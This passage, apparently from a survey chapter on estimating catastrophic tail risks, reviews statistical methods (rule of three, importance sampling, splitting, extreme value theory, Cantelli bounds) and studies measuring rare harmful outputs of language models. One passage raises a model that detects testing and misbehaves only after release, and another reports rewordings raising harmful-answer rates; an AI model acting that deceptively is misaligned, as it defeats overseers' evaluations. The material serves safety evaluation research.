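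The remaining option is to let the agent consult a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical system, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. Judging an agent by this overall chance is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that the average error per decision fall to zero. If each of T decisions has a catastrophe risk of 1/√T, the average risk falls to zero as T grows, but so does the chance of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe.

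The paper's first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The second is that both the added risk and the rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary means and an action that is safe in one case is likely to be safe in similar cases.

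In the 2025 paper, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for an earlier, similar case in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets and in a world where it never sees exactly the same state twice.

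The guarantee weakens quickly as cases become more complicated. If n numbers describe a case, the bound on questions over T decisions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on added risk shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and a logarithm. Ignoring those factors, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions with one number per case and about 530,000 with ten, so the mentor might have to answer more than half the time. A real agent might ask far less often, but it still needs a reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar case, and a small spot on an X-ray may look much like another that is far more dangerous. The proofs also bound the agent's risk only relative to its mentor's, so an agent whose mentor makes a fatal mistake in one case out of 1,000 may learn to make the same mistake.

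## Estimating the probability of an event never seen

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is only as reliable as the estimate of that probability, which designers usually have to make before any catastrophe has happened. They can still use a record of trials without failure to bound it. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

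The 95% describes how reliably the method produces a correct bound. If p were above 3/n, n trials would pass without an event less than 5% of the time. The true p may be far lower than 3/n, or even zero, but this record can't establish that.

To show that a failure is rarer than one in a million, testers therefore need three million clean trials, which many software companies could manage. But ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At one failure per million messages, it would fail 2,500 times a day. Even a day without a failure would only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.2 in a billion, which allows an average of three failures a day.

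The same arithmetic applies to any period. After one year without a catastrophe, the bound is an average of three catastrophes a year. The engine with the risk budget of 1 in 1,000 a year would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe, or 30 billion decisions, to show that it stays within budget.

### Ten billion test hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this calculation to software that controls aircraft and similar systems. Its target is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli add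 that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

Those figures are the average wait for one failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

A possible shortcut is to use the history of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again, and each new bug usually takes longer to appear. A reliability growth model extends this trend to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

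At ten inputs a second, the target is about 2.8 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The trend reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so the testers would wait about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model saves so little time because the last bug's failure rate has to be almost as low as the target rate. The model also has to extend a line through six points across another eleven orders of magnitude.

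### Three programs and a vote

Another possible shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Testers can establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version and then calculate the system's rate from it.

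But if all three teams make the same mistake, the system fails as often as a single version does, at 0.36% per hour, which is more than 300,000 times the rate for independent failures. Separate power supplies and casings make hardware faults roughly independent, but no similar measure keeps programmers on different teams from misreading the same line of a specification.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

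A test can reveal this problem in unreliable programs but cannot rule it out in very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, there is still a 92% chance that nobody has seen a joint failure. The testers might then assume the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate of 3 in ten billion per hour, over 300 times too low. To check for joint failures at the required level, they would have to test the complete system for as long as they would test a single-version system.

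### Where testing is enough

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. For the same target, the table shows the average time to the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system acts | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
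| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warn that slower systems usually need more computing time per decision, and that someone has to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

A company can test many decision engines faster than flight computers, because it can copy the software onto rented machines. At a tenth of a second each, 30 billion simulated decisions would take 95 years on one computer but about five weeks on 1,000. But the result holds only for the simulated conditions.

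Testing also works for modest targets, and a good design can make a modest target sufficient. For example, if a plant needs its emergency shutdown system once in ten years, and the system fails in at most one emergency in 10,000, the plant has an accident no more than once in 100,000 years. To show this failure rate with 95% confidence, engineers need to run 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is practical. They also need to know how often emergencies occur, and to make sure that whatever causes an emergency doesn't also disable the shutdown system.

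### Making failures common and correcting for it

If neither exception applies, engineers can try to learn more from each trial, at the price of a further assumption. One way is importance sampling, the method that simulated option A's large loss earlier. Let p(x) be the real probability of outcome x and q(x) its probability in an altered distribution where failures are common. Then

probability of failure = the average, over draws from q, of p(x)/q(x) for failures and 0 for everything else.

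The formula is exact if q gives some probability to every failure that p allows, but in practice that isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot can give a dangerous answer in two ways, with probabilities of 3 and 7 in ten million, for a total of one in a million. The testers build an altered version that gives the first answer half the time, so each occurrence has a weight of 0.0000003/0.5 = 0.0000006. It gives the second answer only once in ten million draws, so each occurrence has a weight of 7.

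A test of 1,000 draws will then contain about 500 examples of the first answer and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate is 3 in ten million, less than a third of the true probability. Repeating the test gives nearly the same number, so the testers see no sign of an error. About once in 10,000 tests, the second answer turns up and the estimate jumps to 0.7%. Importance sampling therefore depends on the altered system producing every important kind of failure reasonably often.

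Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the method on language models with one, two or four layers, small enough that they could check the estimates by brute force. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code.

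Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost always have missed the target token. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the target token, gave the best estimates. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. The better of these came third, and the simpler one barely improved on guessing the same probability every time.

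Wu and Hilton nevertheless wanted more work on extrapolation, because a search for inputs that cause the event can fail completely. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

### Harmful answers on the ten-thousandth try

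*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies whole answers rather than single tokens. It tested five models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

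Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They weighted each of the unsafe version's answers by how likely the original model was to write it. They could blend the two models' word choices or switch back to the original model partway through an answer to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

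With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

This check covers only the less extreme part of the tail. At a rate of one in 10,000, the direct test yields one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests for which it yielded none. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no direct test of this size could confirm them.

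The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the risk when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

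### One small probability as a product of larger ones

Multilevel splitting follows simulations as they approach disaster. With loss levels ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓ, where ℓ is the catastrophic loss,

P(L > ℓ) = P(L > ℓ₁) × P(L > ℓ₂, given L > ℓ₁) × … and so on up to ℓ.

Suppose the firm simulates a day's trading and sets six loss levels, the last equal to its capital of 20,000. It starts 1,000 runs, and 100 of them pass the first level. The program makes ten copies of each of those 100 runs at the moment it passes the level, and continues the 1,000 copies with new random prices. If a tenth of the runs pass each level, the estimated probability of losing all the capital is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

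The firm has simulated 6,000 partial days. If the copies behave independently, the estimate has a standard error of about 23%. Direct simulation would need about 18 million full days to reach the same accuracy.

Splitting assumes that the designers can measure how close a run is to disaster, and that runs approach it gradually. If a faulty update can ruin the firm in a single step, there is no warning at the lower levels, and the method finds the fault no sooner than direct simulation would. Small errors also compound, so if each of the six factors is 20% too low, their product is 74% too low.

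Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing even one word may change the meaning entirely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply it to activations, which can change by any amount. They measure progress by how far the target token's score is below its strongest competitor's. The algorithm closes this gap in stages, taking small random steps through a distribution fitted to real activations.

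In tests on Wu and Hilton's small models, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token than extrapolation's.

The algorithm can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Even the benchmark is imprecise for the rarest events. Its 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the probability treated as true has a standard error of nearly 50%.

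### Splitting an answer while the model writes it

Liu and colleagues use the weighted ensemble, a method from molecular simulation that is related to splitting. A model begins many answers at once. At set points, the algorithm sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in groups with few answers and drops some from crowded groups. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same.

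Suppose a model has begun 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. Ten look as if they might turn toxic, and 990 look harmless. The algorithm gives each group 500 places, so each answer in the first group now has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each in the second has 0.99/500 = 0.00198. If 50 answers in the first group end up toxic and none in the second do, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. At that rate, direct sampling of 1,000 answers would find about one toxic answer. But the 50 toxic answers all come from the same ten beginnings, so they carry less information than 50 independent cases.

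The estimate is right on average however the algorithm sorts the answers, because the original model generates all the text. Poor sorting only makes the estimate vary more. The method therefore doesn't need a good altered model, but it saves effort only if the sorting predicts which answers will go wrong.

In the main test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about once in 80,000 attempts. Each method used 14,336 samples, and Liu and colleagues ran each variant of their own method and each competing method many times. The last column of the table, calculated from the spread of results across these runs, shows how many direct samples would be as informative as one sample from the method.

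| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs, per 100,000 | Equivalent direct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best sorting | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, sorting by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random sorting | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

The reference value was 1.24 per 100,000. The best version sorted early drafts by the model's activations and later ones by how toxic they already were. It was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates still varied by more than the probability itself, so a single run could easily give an estimate several times too high or too low.

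Importance sampling did worse than direct sampling here, although Angell and colleagues found it saved a factor of 10 or more. This suggests that the savings depend heavily on the case, but it doesn't refute their result, because the developers of a competing method ran the comparison, on one prompt and one small model.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes later. On a different prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, so that more stories counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, estimates from two methods built around the original definition were about 60% off, while those from the versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations were off by 1% or 2%.

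### Extending the tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. An analyst can fit such a shape to the largest values in a sample and extend it to values that nobody has seen. This extrapolation assumes that the sample reaches far enough into the tail to show its final shape, and that no new mechanism produces the more extreme values.

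In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the theory to predict how dangerous the worst query will be after release. For each test query, they measure the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful output. Suppose one query in 100 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁶. On the curve they fit, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold, here by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 3 in 100,000, the worst of 100,000 about 4 in 10,000, and the worst of a million about 3 in 1,000.

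The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. Each forecast used the ten most dangerous queries in a set of 100 to 1,000 to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

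A third of the forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, which is a lot for a safety limit, and some errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

Small chances of harm can add up across many queries, as they do for option A, even when no single query is very dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query produces the harmful output. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries had a smaller average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

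For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. But in practice, a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

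Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates. They measured the risk on 30% of their reworded requests and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, which they did well. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most requests in the second group probably closely resembled some in the first. Entirely new requests would be a harder test.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a test set of 1,000 queries. They expect the same line to continue that far, but nobody has checked whether it does.

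### Why a high estimate may be the better mistake

Underestimating a catastrophic risk is usually much more expensive than overestimating it. If the limit is one in a million and an option's true risk is five in a million, an estimate ten times too low lets the option through, and the firm may go bankrupt. The firm only loses some profit if an estimate ten times too high excludes an option whose true risk is one in five million.

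Wu and Hilton scored their methods with a formula that reflects this difference. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is r − ln r − 1.

| Estimate | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| Correct | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |

An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu replaced the penalty formula with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With equal penalties, splitting beat extrapolation on two of the three small models and roughly tied on the third. With the heavier penalty for underestimates, extrapolation beat splitting because it tended to overestimate.

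Deliberately overestimating probabilities also helps protect against random error. Suppose an estimator's errors on a logarithmic scale are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About one estimate in six is at least ten times too low. If the designers multiply every estimate by 100, only about one in 44 falls below the true probability.

An estimator that always returned 100% would never be too low, but it would exclude every option, so erring high is not good in itself. Extrapolation's bias also varies, which makes it an unreliable safety margin. It seems better to use the least biased method and multiply its results by a stated factor, so that other people can see the margin and argue about its size.

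### The inputs and the judge

All these methods assume that the testers know what inputs the system will receive. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, whereas the tokens in real users' inputs depend on one another. Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly worked with fixed sets of prompts. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

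A test that omits even a rare type of query can greatly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in a billion ordinary queries but once in 100 queries of a type the test omitted. If one real query in a million is of that type, the overall failure rate is 1.1 in 100 million, 11 times the test's estimate. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the model would fail about 27 times a day instead of two or three. People who want the model to fail will also look for the omitted type and use it repeatedly.

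Wu and Hilton raise a harder case, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and misbehaves only after release. They suggest testing with an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in use. The estimation method would then have to be sensitive to extremely small probabilities, and the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude anything the model could do by accident.

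Testers also need a reliable way to recognise the bad event. Most of these studies of harmful answers used another model as the judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable model could produce harm the judge misses. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers at random halves the estimate, which a safety factor can easily cover. But collecting more samples doesn't help if the judge misses one kind of harm completely, because the estimate for that kind stays at zero.

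False alarms matter more as the event becomes rarer. If harmful answers occur once in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are harmless and the estimate is roughly 100 times too high. People can correct this by reading the flagged answers, about 100 in every million, but they would have to read the other roughly 999,900 to find any harmful answers the judge missed.

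## When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Suppose engineers report that a trading engine has a one in a billion chance of ruining its firm this year. Their methods may be good, but they could still have overlooked a way for the engine to fail, chosen the wrong distribution or slipped in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for such mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

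P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

The engineers' report supplies only P(X, given A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Refining the original calculation hardly helps. If the engineers lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

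The correction matters only for very low estimates. If the engineers had reported a risk of 10%, the formula would give 9.9%. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well imply such a number, but nobody can be sure enough that the physics is right to justify an estimate that low.

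### How often careful arguments fail

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Biomedical journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one study cited by Ord and colleagues estimates the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

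An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.5%, the whole argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

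Ord and colleagues also look at the safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. Their argument has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

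The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. After correcting for this, they still arrived at an upper bound on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

### The risk if the argument is flawed

P(X, given not A) is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator that critics feared might create black holes. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

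A firm could look for evidence in its own history. Suppose it finds 200 old safety analyses that turned out to be wrong, none of which led to a ruinous loss. By the rule of three, the chance that a flawed analysis leads to ruin is then at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Combined with a 1% chance of a flaw, this gives a bound of 1.5 in 10,000. To lower the bound for flawed analyses from 1.5% to 1 in 1,000, the firm would need 3,000 of them without a disaster, and they would have to resemble the new analysis.

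Separating kinds of flaw also helps. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that an arithmetical slip makes the estimate ten times too low, and a 0.1% chance that the engineers left out a type of failure that causes ruin once in 100 years. The slip adds less than one in ten billion to the total annual probability of ruin, while the omission adds one in 100,000. The firm should therefore spend its effort looking for omissions. It can also limit the damage from any omission with an exposure cap, which doesn't rely on the engineers' probabilities.

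Another method is to find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of ruin in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about 1 in 10 million. The collider's safety study took this approach. It first gave reasons to expect that any black hole would evaporate. It then argued that a stable one would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Finally, it used the survival of dense stars to show that even a stable, neutral black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

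If a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, nearly any significant mistake in it would mean the true risk is higher, because the estimate has almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, their reasoning raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

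### A bound from the mean and the variance

Designers can lower the chance of a flaw by assuming less. Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss L, and it holds for every distribution that has them.

To derive it, take any margin λ above zero and any number u of zero or more. Whenever L exceeds μ by at least λ, the square (L − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u². Since a square is never negative, it can reach (λ + u)² with a probability of at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)², or its average would be too high. This is smallest when u = σ²/λ, which gives

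P(L ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the limit ε and solving for the margin gives

λ = σ × √(1/ε − 1).

| Limit on the violation probability | Margin for any distribution | Margin for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 31,623 | 6.0 |

Option A from the earlier examples shows that a margin of 100 standard deviations can be needed in full. A gains 10 almost every time and loses 50,000 once in 10,000 decisions, so its standard deviation is about 500. The inequality gives a 1-in-10,000 loss of exactly 50,000. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 1,855.

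Cantelli's inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need an estimate of the variance. Nearly all of A's variance comes from the rare loss. If that loss is missing from the firm's records, the measured standard deviation is zero, and the inequality gives a risk of zero. If losses follow a power law with an index of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and there is no bound.

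The margin can also exclude harmless options. Option B has a standard deviation of about 25, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires room for a loss of about 2,500, which the firm has. But the earlier risk budget's limit of 1 in 10 billion requires a margin of 100,000 standard deviations, or about 2.5 million. The firm would have to reject B, although B never loses more than 100. A designer who knows an option's largest possible loss should use that figure instead of the margin.

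### Learning with Cantelli's inequality

The inequality also suits a learning agent, because the agent cannot learn much from events it almost never sees. Suppose violations are limited to 1 in 10,000 episodes and the agent has 1,000 practice episodes. An algorithm that counts violations will usually count none. One that uses CVaR must average the worst 0.01% of episodes, which is a tenth of one episode. The inequality uses the mean and variance, which draw on every episode that has a cost.

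Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a training method called Canary on this idea. With ℓ as the limit on an episode's total cost, the policy has to satisfy

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ.

Computing the variance requires the average of the squared total cost, which can't be split into a sum over steps as it stands. Canary solves this by adding the cost so far, y, to the state and assigning the value c² + 2yc to a step that costs c. If an episode has costs of 3 and then 4, the values are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which sum to 49, the square of the total cost of 7.

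Tangri and Calliess trained policies on three simulated tasks: a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that has to avoid hazards (PointGoal), and a small grid with icy squares (IcyLake). The limit on violation probability was 2%, and each method had 30 training runs per task. The table compares Canary with a method that limits CVaR and a version of CPO that counts violations. A run passes if its average violation probability over the second half of training is within the limit.

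| Task | Method | Average violation probability | Runs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
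| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the safest method on two tasks and tied for safest on PointGoal, but it earned the least reward of these three methods on every task. On IcyLake it earned over a quarter less reward than CVaR-CPO, which averaged almost exactly the permitted violation rate.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary never met its own constraint. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 2% with Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of seven standard deviations. The typical run had 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, which guarantee only 2.6% and 3.8%. The policies mostly stayed under 2% because the real cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows. Their tails were still much heavier than a normal distribution's, so assuming normality would have understated the risk by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal.

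A 2% limit is also far looser than the limits people set for catastrophes. The method is stable under strict limits only if a good share of episodes have some cost. A battery drains a little in every episode, which gives the agent something to learn from. Option A gives it no such signal, because it has no cost until it bankrupts the firm.

### Sets of possible distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation generalises this approach. Designers choose an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution they regard as possible, and accept an option only if

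the highest P(L > ℓ) over all distributions in the set ≤ ε.

Cantelli's inequality covers the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Other ambiguity sets start from a reference distribution, such as one fitted to data, and include everything within a chosen distance of it. Designers can measure the distance in several ways:

- The Wasserstein distance (of order 1) is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
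- A divergence compares probabilities. If an outcome is x times as likely as in the reference, the divergence charges f(x), averaged over the reference distribution. The widely used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(x) = x ln x, and the chi-squared divergence has f(x) = (x − 1)²/2. A much faster-growing choice is f(x) = (x − 1)²eˣ.

The choice makes little difference at moderate limits but a very large difference at strict ones. The table shows how much capital the firm needs when the reference distribution is exponential with an average loss of 1 and the permitted distance is 0.01.

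| Limit | Reference distribution only | Fast-growing divergence | Chi-squared | KL or Wasserstein | Any distribution with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 32.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 110 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 10,015 | 1,001 |

A distance of 0.01 means something different in each column, so the comparison to make is how fast each column grows. The Wasserstein column grows so quickly because moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 over a distance of 100 uses up the allowance of 0.01, but so does moving a probability of one in a million over a distance of 10,000. The rarer the event, the further out the set allows it to lie. (The KL figures are the same only because the reference is exponential.)

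Deo and Murthy prove that this pattern is general. As the limit becomes stricter, sets based on KL divergence, Wasserstein distance or moments such as the variance can make the required capacity grow at a completely different rate than it would under the reference distribution. In their transport problem, with a KL distance of 0.1 and light-tailed demand, the robust plan cost 33% more than the ordinary one at 95% reliability and 120% more at 99.2%. With heavy-tailed demand, it cost 235% more and 9,067% more at the same two reliability levels.

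A chi-squared divergence raises the cost of the robust plan by a constant factor if tails are light, but by a growing factor if they are heavy. A fast-growing divergence keeps costs roughly in proportion in both cases, as does a set that fixes the distribution of each risk and leaves open only how the risks depend on one another. Suppose the firm has ten risks, each with the exponential distribution above. If the total loss exceeds some amount, the loss from at least one risk must exceed a tenth of that amount. Capital of 161 is therefore enough to meet a limit of one in a million, however the ten risks depend on one another.

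Whether the sets that require the most caution are needlessly conservative depends on what the designers doubt. The sets that require less caution rely on the reference distribution's tail being roughly right. That is reasonable if a firm has good data on each risk and is unsure only whether the risks will occur together. If it doubts the tail itself, the extra caution of a Wasserstein set is justified, because the set includes distributions with tails as heavy as a power law. Under a very strict limit, though, such a set will rule out nearly every option, and the firm would do better to cap its exposure.

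### Losses with an infinite average

Some tails are so heavy that the expected loss is infinite, as with a Pareto index of 1 or less. A system that maximises expected value can't compare two options with such tails, because both score minus infinity, even if a disaster is a million times less likely with one of them.

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a forecast can have a heavy tail even when the underlying risk does not. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but economists have to estimate its variance from a limited number of observations, their uncertainty about the variance gives their forecast a Student-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail.

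Suppose that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C² to a society that consumes C, so halving consumption makes the extra unit worth four times as much. With a normal forecast, very low values of C are so improbable that the average worth of an extra unit is finite. With a Student-t forecast, the worth grows faster than the probability shrinks as C falls, so the average is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything it has today for one guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

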